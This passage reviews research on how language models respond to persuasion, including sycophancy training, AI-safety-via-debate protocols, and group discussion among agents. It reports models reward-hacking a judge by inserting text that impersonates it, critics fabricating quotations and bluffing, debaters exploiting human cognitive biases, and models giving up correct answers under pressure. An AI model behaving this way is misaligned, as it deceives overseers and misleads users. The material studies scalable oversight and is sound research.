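Stengel-Eskin and colleagues examined what the trained 8B model used to decide whether to adopt its partner's answer or keep its own. They fitted a logistic regression, a formula that predicts a yes-or-no outcome from several features, to a set of these decisions. Two features predicted 95.9 percent of them: how probable the model found its own answer and how probable it found its partner's. Adding how confident each reply sounded, how much the untrained model's answers varied, and whether the partner was right raised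 this only to 96.4 percent.

In effect, the model had learned to compare the two answers and take the more plausible one. This works because recognising an answer is often easier than producing it. A model that answers "Elton John" with low confidence may still assign "Shirley Bassey" a much higher probability once somebody suggests it. The untrained models also had this information, but often accepted the other answer without using it.

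The same habit could fail when the truth seems implausible to the model. Suppose the model gives a claim a 2 percent chance, and its partner sends an argument with a likelihood ratio of 100. By Bayes' rule, the odds rise from 1/49 to 100/49, a probability of about 67 percent, so the model should switch. If it only compares how plausible the answers seemed beforehand, it will keep its original answer. Corrections of popular misconceptions, surprising research results and events that happened after the model's training can all seem implausible in this way. A partner who wants to mislead the model can exploit the habit by choosing the most plausible falsehood.

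Trivia questions hide this weakness because their answers usually appear many times in the text that models learn from, so the plausible answer is usually the true one. However, the regression included no measure of how good the partner's argument was, so it can't show whether an excellent argument for an unlikely answer would have succeeded.

### Knowledge and safety questions

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* introduced a harder test, DuET-PD, in 2025. It has 1,300 exam questions on subjects such as law and chemistry, and 946 safety questions in which exactly one option is safe. If a model first answers correctly, a simulated user spends three turns arguing for a wrong option that another model picked as the most plausible. If the model first answers wrongly, the user argues for the right option. Some users only repeat the answer, while others also offer logic or evidence, cite an expert or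 institution, or appeal to positive or negative emotion. After each turn, the researchers ask the model the original question again, but leave this check out of the conversation history so that it can't influence later replies.

On the exam questions, three misleading turns reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.85 to 27.32 percent. GPT-4o kept about half of its right answers, while Llama-3.1-8B kept only 3 percent. The paper describes GPT-4o as keeping its correct stance in 27 percent of cases, but that figure is a share of all questions, including those GPT-4o got wrong at the start.

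Safety answers were harder to change, whether they were right or wrong. GPT-4o gave up only 12 percent of its right answers on the safety questions, but it accepted 26 percent of corrections, compared with 85 percent on the exam questions. On the safety questions, five of the seven open-weight models gave up right answers more often than they accepted corrections.

The arguments did little to help models tell truth from falsehood. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, adding evidence to a bare assertion raised the success rate of corrections by about 8 points and that of misleading claims by about 9. For the open-weight models, repeating the answer worked at least as well as arguing for it.

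The researchers then used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B on conversations from half the questions and tested it on the other half. Another model wrote the preferred replies. The resist-only data contained replies that refuted misleading claims, while the Holistic DPO data also contained replies that accepted corrections. They compared both with a prompt telling the model to be cautious and consider all the evidence.

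| Llama-3.1-8B after three turns | Exam: gives up right answers | Exam: accepts corrections | Safety: gives up right answers | Safety: accepts corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 97% | 99% | 94% | 72% |
| Cautious prompt | 95% | 99% | 81% | 87% |
| Resist-only DPO | 7% | 14% | 1% | 1% |
| Holistic DPO | 74% | 89% | 14% | 70% |

Holistic DPO raised accuracy on safety questions after three misleading turns from 4 to 77 percent, and the model accepted corrections almost as often as before. On exam questions, the rate of accepted corrections fell by about 9 points, and the model still gave up nearly three-quarters of its right answers. A rough d′ calculated from these rates, which measures how well the model told right challenges from wrong ones, rose from −1.0 to 1.6 on safety questions but only from 0.4 to 0.6 on exam questions.

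The most likely explanation is that the model learned to prefer the harmless option whatever anyone says. That habit carries over to new safety questions without any need to weigh arguments, but no similar habit would identify the right answer to a chemistry exam question. Such a habit would also explain why the model's accuracy on safety questions, measured before any persuasion, rose from 72 to 89 percent.

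After training, the model initially got only about 50 of the 472 safety test questions wrong. The 70 percent figure for corrections is based on those few questions, which makes it harder to generalise. The test also used the same seven approaches to persuasion as the training, so it doesn't show whether the model would resist tactics it wasn't trained on.

### Later attempts on newer models

Ma and colleagues found that training four small models only to resist pressure often made them worse at using evidence. In 2026 they also tried balanced training on the same models, adding examples that taught them to correct themselves when given evidence. This improved both behaviours in 9 of 16 combinations of model and data set. One of the best results was on questions about obscure people and works, where Llama-3.1-8B yielded to pressure 47 points less often and used evidence to correct itself 14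 to 20 points more often, depending on how the evidence was presented.

Qwen3-8B, the model that needed the training least, responded worst. Before training, it gave up only 17 percent of its right answers under pressure, compared with 50 to 74 percent for the others. Training it on both sets made it yield more often on three of the four data sets, and training it only to resist did so on all four. We don't know why, but the result suggests that training methods developed on models that yield very easily may not suit models that already resist fairly well, as several recent ones do.

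### Training without an answer key

All the balanced methods so far require questions with known answers. Somebody has to know that Bassey is right before the scoring rule can give a higher score to the reply that defends her. Models most need good judgement on questions without known answers, such as whether a forecast will come true or whether a new argument about a design flaw is sound. Balanced training on trivia did carry over to other data sets, but the questions in those also had known answers.

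Rewarding correct answers can also teach a model a strategy that fails when all its peers are wrong. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave a model the answers of two peers, one always right and one always wrong, along with five earlier rounds showing which was which. They trained it with a reward for correct final answers. A small Qwen model reached 86.5 percent on mathematics problems when it could read its peers' reasoning. When the researchers swapped the peers' roles, so that the one with the good record was now wrong, accuracy barely changed, which shows that the model had mostly ignored the records. When both peers were wrong, accuracy dropped to 48.7 percent, well below the 64.9 percent the same model reached when trained on its own. The reward had taught it to pick the better of two solutions, because one of them was always right during training.

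A balanced data set can teach a model a similar assumption. If half of the challenges in training are right, the model may learn to yield about as often as it should when half of all challenges are right, even on a platform where the share is very different.

Zhou and colleagues tried to fix the first problem by splitting the task in two. The model first reads only the peers' past answers and writes a profile of each peer. It then sees the new question with the profiles instead of the past answers. During training, it receives a separate reward for naming the more reliable peer. Even without training, the split raised the small Qwen model's accuracy on mathematics from 57 to 68 percent. The method still needs checked answers to past questions, but not to the new one, so it could help with questions nobody can check yet. The test was easy, though, because one peer was always reliable and the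 other never was.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, trained a model without an answer key. They showed it a true-or-false question and a user's opinion, then sampled 64 responses. Each response gave an answer and predicted what percentage of people would say "true". An answer earned a reward if it was more common among the 64 than the responses had predicted. If 60 percent said "true" and all of them had predicted 40 percent, a "true" response earned log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and a "false" response lost the same amount. Accurate predictions earned a further reward. The idea is that honest answers tend to be more common than predicted, while answers that predictably echo the user are only as common as predicted and so earn nothing.

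In a 3-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that changed when the user expressed an opinion fell from 23 to 4 percent, and accuracy under this pressure rose from 80 to 93 percent. Rewarding the model for known right answers did about as well. Results on four other models were mixed, with little change in three of them. The score counts any change of answer as a failure, even from wrong to right, so it can't show whether the model still accepted corrections. Most importantly, the reward is based on what the model already tends to believe, so if most of its responses share a mistake, the training can't detect it.

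Reasoning through a question first can sometimes help a model both resist wrong answers and accept right ones. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models against peers who unanimously backed one answer. Five prompts meant to reduce conformity all made models accept fewer right answers, and this loss was usually larger than the gain in resisting wrong ones. One prompt told the model to judge on the merits and change its answer only for a reason it could name. On a broad exam, it raised the share of right answers that models kept by 5 points but lowered the share of corrections they accepted by 11. Asking models to reason through the question first raised resistance by 7 points and acceptance by 10 in mathematics and the physical sciences. It made no clear difference to either in subjects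 that depend on recall.

Hussain and Nielbo conclude that a model needs information from outside the exchange to get better at both accepting corrections and resisting falsehoods, and that new instructions can't supply it. Balanced training is more consistent with this conclusion than it first seems, because it taught models to use knowledge they already had but abandoned too quickly. The same training wouldn't help a model that has no relevant knowledge and can't derive the answer.

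One partial solution is to use questions whose answers the trainer knows but the model doesn't, such as questions about events after its training, unpublished measurements or invented worlds. If the model found half the truths in the data implausible, it could no longer score well by comparing plausibility and would have to look at the evidence and arguments. Trainers could also reward something other than the final answer, as Atwell and colleagues do by training for consistency with Bayes' rule. Other researchers have models learn by debating in front of a judge. A trainer can often check whether one step of a proof follows from the last, or whether a program passes a test, long before anyone knows whether the whole argument is right.

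## Opposing arguments before a judge

In judged debate, two AI systems argue before a human or model judge, who decides which of them wins. The aim is to narrow a question the judge can't answer down to one step the judge can check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train systems whose work is too complex for people to assess directly.

In their game, both agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge decides which agent said the most true and useful things. That agent wins and the other loses.

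Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, the judge only needs to check that claim. A full comparison of the two places would be a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate follows a single branch because each agent attacks where it thinks the other is weakest.

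The proposal depends on honest agents having an advantage. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they accept that only experiments can show where this is true. If it is, each agent's best strategy is to tell the truth and look for what the other has missed.

Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve, gives a precise version of the argument. Let H(q, x, y) be 1 if the judge sides with Alice on question q after she opens with x and Bob replies with y. Alice can force a win if

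there is an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y.

With one speaker, the judge can reliably accept only answers whose evidence it can check alone. Each further turn allows the question to include another "there is" or "for every", and with enough turns, perfect players can settle questions far beyond the judge's own abilities. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below about a billion, and the judge has no time to count them. Alice must then say how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, picks that half. After 30 rounds of halving, a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

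Irving and colleagues tested a simple version of debate with pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that could see nothing else. When the judge saw six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest side won 88.9 percent of the time. Neither program could lie about a pixel, so the experiment tested only whether an opponent helps protect the judge from selectively chosen evidence. The dishonest program also had to name its false digit in advance. When it could change its answer during the debate, the honest side won only 74.4 percent of the time.

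### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

The halving method works only if Bob knows which half of Alice's count is wrong, and a real player, unlike a perfect one, might not know. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reports that in debates between people, mostly about physics questions, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, a difficulty known as the obfuscated-arguments problem.

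Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, an enormous number used as a challenge in cryptography. The honest debater says it has smaller prime factors and supports this with a reliable test that shows factors exist without finding them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without factoring the number. The dishonest debater can also insist that the honest proof contains a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could see through this trick. But on their physics questions, they found no way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones, which were also long and depended on many steps.

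*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the opponent an easier task. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to state how probable each one is, not find the false one. Alice then chooses a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither player can locate a flaw, Bob wins.

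Suppose Alice's argument needs all 100 of its steps to be true, but exactly one is false and neither player knows which. Bob gives each step a 99 percent probability of being true. His estimates are right on average, so Alice gains nothing by disputing his estimate for any particular step, and Bob can defeat the argument without finding the error.

An honest argument that needs all of its 100 steps to be true has the same problem, because Bob can again say 99 percent and a judge can hardly distinguish that from 100. The protocol therefore guarantees success only to an honest prover who can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its steps. An argument that needs only 90 of its 100 steps to be true is much more stable. If each step is 99 percent likely, the expected number of false steps is one, and the chance of more than ten is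 at most 1 in 11. The conclusion is then at least 90 percent likely, however the errors are related. A programmer could aim for this kind of argument by supplying many overlapping tests, so that the case for the program doesn't depend on any one of them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a false argument, stable or not, with about as much computation as its opponent uses. However, the protocol also rejects true claims supported only by unstable arguments, so it sacrifices some corrective persuasion for protection against misleading persuasion. The original proof contained an error, which a July 2026 version fixed by changing the definition of stability. The theorem covers idealised players, so it doesn't show that language models would learn to play this way.

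### Judges who cannot see the evidence

Researchers test whether an opponent helps the judge by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single speaker argues for an answer and the judge can ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. A model reading a message from one other agent is also in that position.

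In the first experiments, debates of one or two turns didn't significantly help people answer questions about long stories, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Longer debates, in which the debaters had read a text that the judge could not see, produced clearer gains. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models argue for three rounds about science-fiction stories. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations, which a tool had checked against the story. In consultancy, a single speaker addressed the judge and argued for the wrong answer half the time.

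| How the judge answered | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, without the story | 48% | 60% |
| After consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| After debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the speakers more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made judges more accurate when two debaters argued opposing sides, because it helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one, but it made them less accurate when a single consultant argued without an opponent.

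Part of the benefit came from the quotations, which gave judges evidence they didn't have. Model judges that read the whole story did even better, scoring 92.5 percent. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and other subjects, where the judge had the same information as the debaters but was usually a weaker model. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks in the paper. But it clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see. On the other tasks, the gains were small or absent.

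Consultancy is also easy to outperform when half the consultants are told to argue for a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the consultant chose its own answer, and found that the judge was equally convinced by right and wrong choices. When they gave the consultant an opponent, the judge became slightly less likely to accept right answers and much less likely to accept wrong ones. Both 2024 studies used models that are now old, and neither settled whether an opponent can help a judge that already has all the evidence but finds it hard to assess.

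### A critic that knows more than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from coloured grids. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. The same model, acting as critic, then read the solution, said whether it agreed, and gave its reasons. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. A weaker judge, which could see the problem and the solution, then labelled the solution correct or incorrect. The consultancy condition had no critic.

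They scored judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy can flatter a judge that accepts everything. For each label,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For each label, "correct" or "incorrect", precision is how often the judge is right when it uses that label, and recall is the share of cases deserving the label that receive it. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the two labels. If 70 percent of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts them all is 70 percent accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 41 percent.

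The table shows how much debate improved on consultancy for each pair of models. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
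| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better at classifying solutions than a judge who saw only the solution. In the other two, the critic had little or no advantage. All the debater models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, but a critic was useful only if it was also better at checking than the judge.

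The judges also used the critic differently. Suppose the critic says that a program fails when the input is an empty list. One judge might check this by tracing what the program does with an empty list, while another might treat it as testimony and simply side with either the critic or the proposer, who says the program works. In the two pairings that gained nothing, adding a critic made judges check less. An opponent can therefore make a listener less vigilant, if the listener weighs the disagreement instead of examining the problem.

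Where debate worked, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. A single critique provided almost all of the benefit, since removing the later rebuttals left 94 to 99 percent of verdicts unchanged in the successful pairings. On code, judges still did worse with a second independent consultant than with debate, so the gain there came from criticism and not just from more text.

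With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the first pairing shrank to 7.3 points. Five pairings are also too few to separate the effects of the critic's advantage and the judge's checking, since three pairings had both and two had neither. The successful pairings also had the most capable models. Showing whether both conditions are necessary would require pairing a critic that has a clear advantage with a judge that doesn't check.

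### Human judges and model judges

People and models may respond differently to an opponent. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total and many with models. The judges chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development that few people know much about. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the people started with a false belief about the general topic. A person who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for example, will tend to accept other false claims that fit this belief. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both statements.

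In the main debate experiment, the share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it. In consultancy, it fell from 51 to 49 percent. The rise in the debate group is unlikely to be due to chance, but the group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so some people may only have lost confidence in a false belief. The experiment included only about 90 of the 507 people, too few to show clearly that 57.6 percent is better than guessing. The benefit looked larger when the researchers combined several people's verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, with accuracy rising from 46 to 65 percent.

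Models started out knowing more, and the debates affected them unevenly. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, though this drop could be due to chance, and the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48 percent. When Carro and colleagues also instructed models to start from a true or a false view of the topic, debate improved GPT-4o by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10, while three other commercial models changed little.

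Claude Sonnet 4 lost a similar number of points in debate and in consultancy, so the opponent gave it no extra protection. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which fits the 2024 results. The models probably knew many of these facts from training, so the debate gave them little new evidence but did give them a well-argued case for the false statement.

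Adding more model judges didn't solve the problem. In one set of tests, three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each instructed to start from a true or false view, read a debate and then discussed it with one another. In panels of three, among judges who were in the minority after the debate, 26 percent of those who were right gave up their answer during the discussion, while 18 percent of those who were wrong switched to the right one. In panels of seven, the figures were 17 and 9 percent. In the panels of three, the minority judges who were right gave up their answer more often even though they had reported more confidence than those who were wrong.

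Panels made up of different models showed the opposite pattern. In panels of seven, 11 percent of the minority judges who were right gave in to the majority, and 28 percent of those who were wrong corrected themselves. The difference between uniform and mixed panels was clear with seven judges but could be due to chance with three. The mix of models may not be the only cause, because members of mixed panels also had instructions to play people of different backgrounds. The instructed views may also have affected the results, since a model may hold on to an instructed falsehood more firmly than to an instructed truth.

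### Training models through debate

Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a way to train models, and training creates a problem that a single test can't reveal. A model rewarded whenever a judge approves of its answer will gradually learn which mistakes the judge makes. Judge hacking is winning the judge's approval by exploiting those mistakes instead of by being right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes one attempt to train models to debate, which raised the judge's accuracy on story questions by about 4 percent. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) later asked, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, whether an opponent can prevent judge hacking over a long training run.

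A model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash played two roles while training on difficult mathematics problems. As the generator, it wrote a solution, and as the critic, it argued that the solution was wrong. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training and voted eight times on whether each solution's final answer was correct. If a share r of the votes went to the generator, the generator received a reward of r and the critic received 1 − r. With six votes out of eight, for example, the generator received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

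Kenton and colleagues compared this with a one-sided baseline, in which the judge saw only the solution, and with training on verified answers, in which a program checked the final answer against a key. In the other two conditions, they used the key only to measure the results.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| One-sided baseline | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Verified answers | 77.3% |

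Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the baseline and verified answers, a gain of about 2 points. That gain is small, and debate's effect after accuracy peaked matters more. In the baseline, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained them. The judge's verdicts became shorter, more superficial and less closely related to the truth. With a critic, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. A trainer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that doesn't require stopping at the right moment is valuable.

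The critic could hack the judge too. In early runs with no length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. Penalties for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words restored the balance, though a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless the trainer restricts the players.

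The rewards help explain this behaviour. The critic was rewarded for every vote against a solution, even a correct one. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions and often did early in training, but by the end they rarely conceded anything. They had learned to point out skipped steps, which could be useful, and to quibble over the wording of the problem. When a critic always objects, the likelihood ratio of the objection itself is 1, and only its content can help the judge. Elasky and colleagues' critic was free to agree, so its choice of side could also carry information.

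Bluffing became a bigger problem when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than fifty words. The critic then often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the generator reply improved both the judge's verdicts and the generator's accuracy, although the replies contained accusations and words in all capitals. Elasky and colleagues found almost no benefit from rebuttals, but their critics had not been trained to win, and a reply is more useful when the critic has learned to bluff.

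In a further test, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train the critic to classify solutions, and it learned to do so accurately. It improved only slowly when they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Since the critic could learn to recognise wrong solutions, the obstacle seems to have been that the judge was stubborn or inconsistent.

These results come from mathematics, where each problem has a definite answer. They may not carry over to questions of value or judgement, where a weak judge has less to check. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar study by Wells and colleagues, in which training raised accuracy but the critic increasingly deceived the judge. That study used easier problems and limited the model's reasoning, which may explain the difference.

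### Style and belief

Human judges have weaknesses that a debater could learn to exploit. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read one debate each about a detective story and decide which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to dwell on an early piece of information, use more words, reason fallaciously or add professional jargon. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

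Together, the changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. A side that would otherwise have won half the time would win nearly 59 percent of the time, whether or not it was right. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from about 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant by itself, so it isn't clear which techniques work.

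The experiment probably understates what an opponent can do about such tactics. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side and left the other unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the fallacy or explain the jargon. They also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six models. The result still matters for training, because a debater that gains 8.6 points by changing its style has an incentive to do so.

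The debaters' own beliefs are another complication. The premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie concerns speakers who know they are lying, but most experiments assign one debater the wrong answer regardless of what it believes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) instead used 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions on which each of four models gave consistent answers when asked repeatedly and in different words. The models argued both for and against their own views before a judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed.

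This supports the premise about lying, but a false belief can have the same advantage. If two debaters share a misconception, the one assigned to defend the truth will be arguing against its own belief. The finding may also reflect the judge's opinions, since models trained on similar text may hold similar views. Consistent with this, when another model compared the arguments directly, it rated those that went against the speaker's belief as better, especially for clarity and relevance. Better writing therefore doesn't explain why the sincere arguments won.

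When the models could choose a side, they preferred to argue for the one they expected the judge to favour, even when they believed the opposite. Two agents that both try to please the same listener might therefore agree, and the listener would hear no opposing argument.

### When an opponent protects a listener

A made-up example shows how much the outcome depends on the judge. A critic earns a reward whenever a project rejects a change to its code, so it objects to every change. It finds the real fault in 80 percent of faulty changes and otherwise bluffs. The judge recognises 90 percent of the real faults the critic points out.

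If the judge also sees through 90 percent of bluffs, it rejects 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 percent of faulty changes and only 10 percent of sound ones. If it sees through half of them, it rejects 82 percent of faulty changes but also 50 percent of sound ones. The likelihood ratio of a rejection drops from 7.4 to about 1.6, even though the critic is just as good at finding faults. If the judge believes every objection, it rejects every change, so the critic doesn't help it tell faulty changes from sound ones.

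An opponent therefore protects a listener when it can find errors the listener would miss and describe them in a way the listener can check. The first condition explains why debate helped judges who could not see the text, and why critics with no advantage over the judge added nothing. It also suggests that a listener should be careful about using a copy of the speaker as the critic. A copy may catch slips well, as Elasky and colleagues' critics did, but it will probably share the speaker's mistaken beliefs. The second condition fails when an argument is so long that nobody can locate its flaw, or when the listener is too weak to test a specific objection.

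When two honest advisers disagree, a judge can sometimes do better if they cooperate than if they argue opposing sides. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two models look for the point on which their disagreement depended and change their answers if the other's evidence was better. On expert-level questions, the judge was right 62.1 percent of the time with this method and 49.2 percent with a standard debate in which neither side could concede. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers follow their instructions and reason reliably. If both settle on the same wrong answer, the judge will usually accept it. An opponent is still worth having when one of the advisers might be dishonest.

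When a model receives an argument from an agent with something to gain, its easiest protection is one critique from a capable model that doesn't share the agent's interest. The listener should then test the specific fault the critic names, by running the program on the input said to break it or checking the disputed line of the proof. If the listener can't test anything the critic says, it has only a second piece of testimony, which may be a reason to be less confident in the first agent's claim but is rarely a good enough reason to adopt the critic's answer.

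## How persuasion spreads through groups of agents

Many multi-model systems have no separate judge. The models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. When an argument persuades one model, that model can repeat it in its own words, and the others may mistake the repetition for independent support.

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced the standard form of group discussion. As in Batra and colleagues' experiments, several copies of a model each answer separately, then revise their answers over a few rounds. The majority answer in the final round becomes the group's answer. On six tasks, including choosing chess moves and answering factual questions, this method did better than a single model that reasoned step by step or reviewed its own work. The gain could have come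 from the exchange of arguments or just from having several answers to choose between.

### Discussion compared with a vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated these two explanations by taking a majority vote on the answers given before any discussion. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven test sets, on subjects such as arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. The table shows average accuracy.

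| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the five first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of discussion | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of discussion | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Discussion usually beat a single copy of a model, but voting without discussion did better still. The gap between voting and discussion was largest in arithmetic, where accuracy was 81 percent for one copy of Qwen, 99 percent for a vote on the copies' first answers, and only 67 percent for the group after five rounds of discussion. With a larger version of Qwen, voting and the standard form of discussion scored within a point of each other on school mathematics. Discussion did slightly better on medical questions when the copies played people in different professions. These models are small and old, but Batra and colleagues also found only about a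 one-point benefit from discussion in newer ones, along with more unanimous errors.

### Why the average belief stays flat

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple model of an agent. Each agent keeps points for every possible answer and picks an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the points. When it reads the group's answers, including its own, it adds one point to an answer for each agent that gave it.

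Suppose an agent has three points for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60 percent of the time, and the other four agents are the same. On average, three of the five answers in a round are right. The agent's tally then becomes six points against four, which is still 60 percent. More generally, an agent with n points in total that gives the right answer with probability p has np points for that answer. If it reads m answers, mp of them are right on average, so its expected belief after the round is

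(np + mp) / (n + m) = p.

Beliefs do shift within individual groups. If all five agents answer correctly, each one's belief in the right answer rises to 80 percent, and if only one does, it falls to 40 percent. But the gains and losses cancel out on average, a process mathematicians call a martingale. In the experiments, the average accuracy of the individual copies did stay nearly flat from round to round.

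A vote on the first answers does better because it combines them before the agents can influence one another. If five agents each have an independent 60 percent chance of being right on a question with two options, the majority is right 68 percent of the time. After discussion, each agent may still be right 60 percent of the time, but the agents tend to be right or wrong together, so counting their votes adds little. Voting makes the result worse when most agents favour the same wrong answer. If each of the five has an independent 40 percent chance of being right, the majority is right only 32 percent of the time.

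The derivation assumes that every answer adds one point, whatever argument comes with it. If right answers added two points each because they came with better arguments, a round with three right answers and two wrong ones would leave the tally at nine against four, or 69 percent. So discussion can help, but only if agents respond more strongly to right answers than to wrong ones. The derivation also assumes that the agents start with similar beliefs. If they don't, an agent that knows less than its peers should gain from listening to them, and one that knows more should lose.

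To estimate how much accuracy groups lose when agents abandon correct answers, Choi and colleagues ran a version in which any agent that reached the right answer kept it. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was 83 percent, compared with 71 percent in ordinary discussion, and 6 points higher than the simple vote. No real group could follow this rule, because it requires an answer key, and it also preserves lucky guesses. In one practical version, agents kept an answer that matched the previous majority, and in another, they sometimes copied the majority. These versions reached 75 to 76 percent after five rounds, slightly below the simple vote.

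### One member that never updates

The agents in that model all respond to one another in the same way. An older model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot described in 1974, can show what happens when one agent doesn't respond at all. Each agent's opinion is a number from 0 (certain that a claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). In every round, an open-minded agent adopts the group's average opinion, with its own included in the average.

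Suppose two agents start at 0 and one starts at 1. If all three average, they all move to 1/3 and stay there. If the third never moves, the other two go to

- (0 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 1/3 after one round,
- (1/3 + 1/3 + 1) / 3 = 5/9 after two rounds,
- (5/9 + 5/9 + 1) / 3 = 19/27 after three rounds.

The open agents' distance from 1 shrinks by a third each round, so after t rounds they are at 1 − (2/3)^t, and after ten rounds they are 98 percent sure of the claim. The fixed member doesn't need a good argument or a high reputation. If the open agents gave its opinion only 5 percent of the weight, they would still end up agreeing with it, but more slowly, reaching 40 percent after ten rounds.

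These results don't depend on whether the claim is true. If it is false, one stubborn member has captured the group. If it is true, that member has corrected the other two, who would have pulled it down to 1/3 if it had been open-minded. Stubborn members can also protect a group from capture. Suppose the claim is false and a fourth member never moves from 0. The open agents then settle where x = (x + x + 1 + 0) / 4, which is 1/2. With three members fixed at 0, they settle at 1/4.

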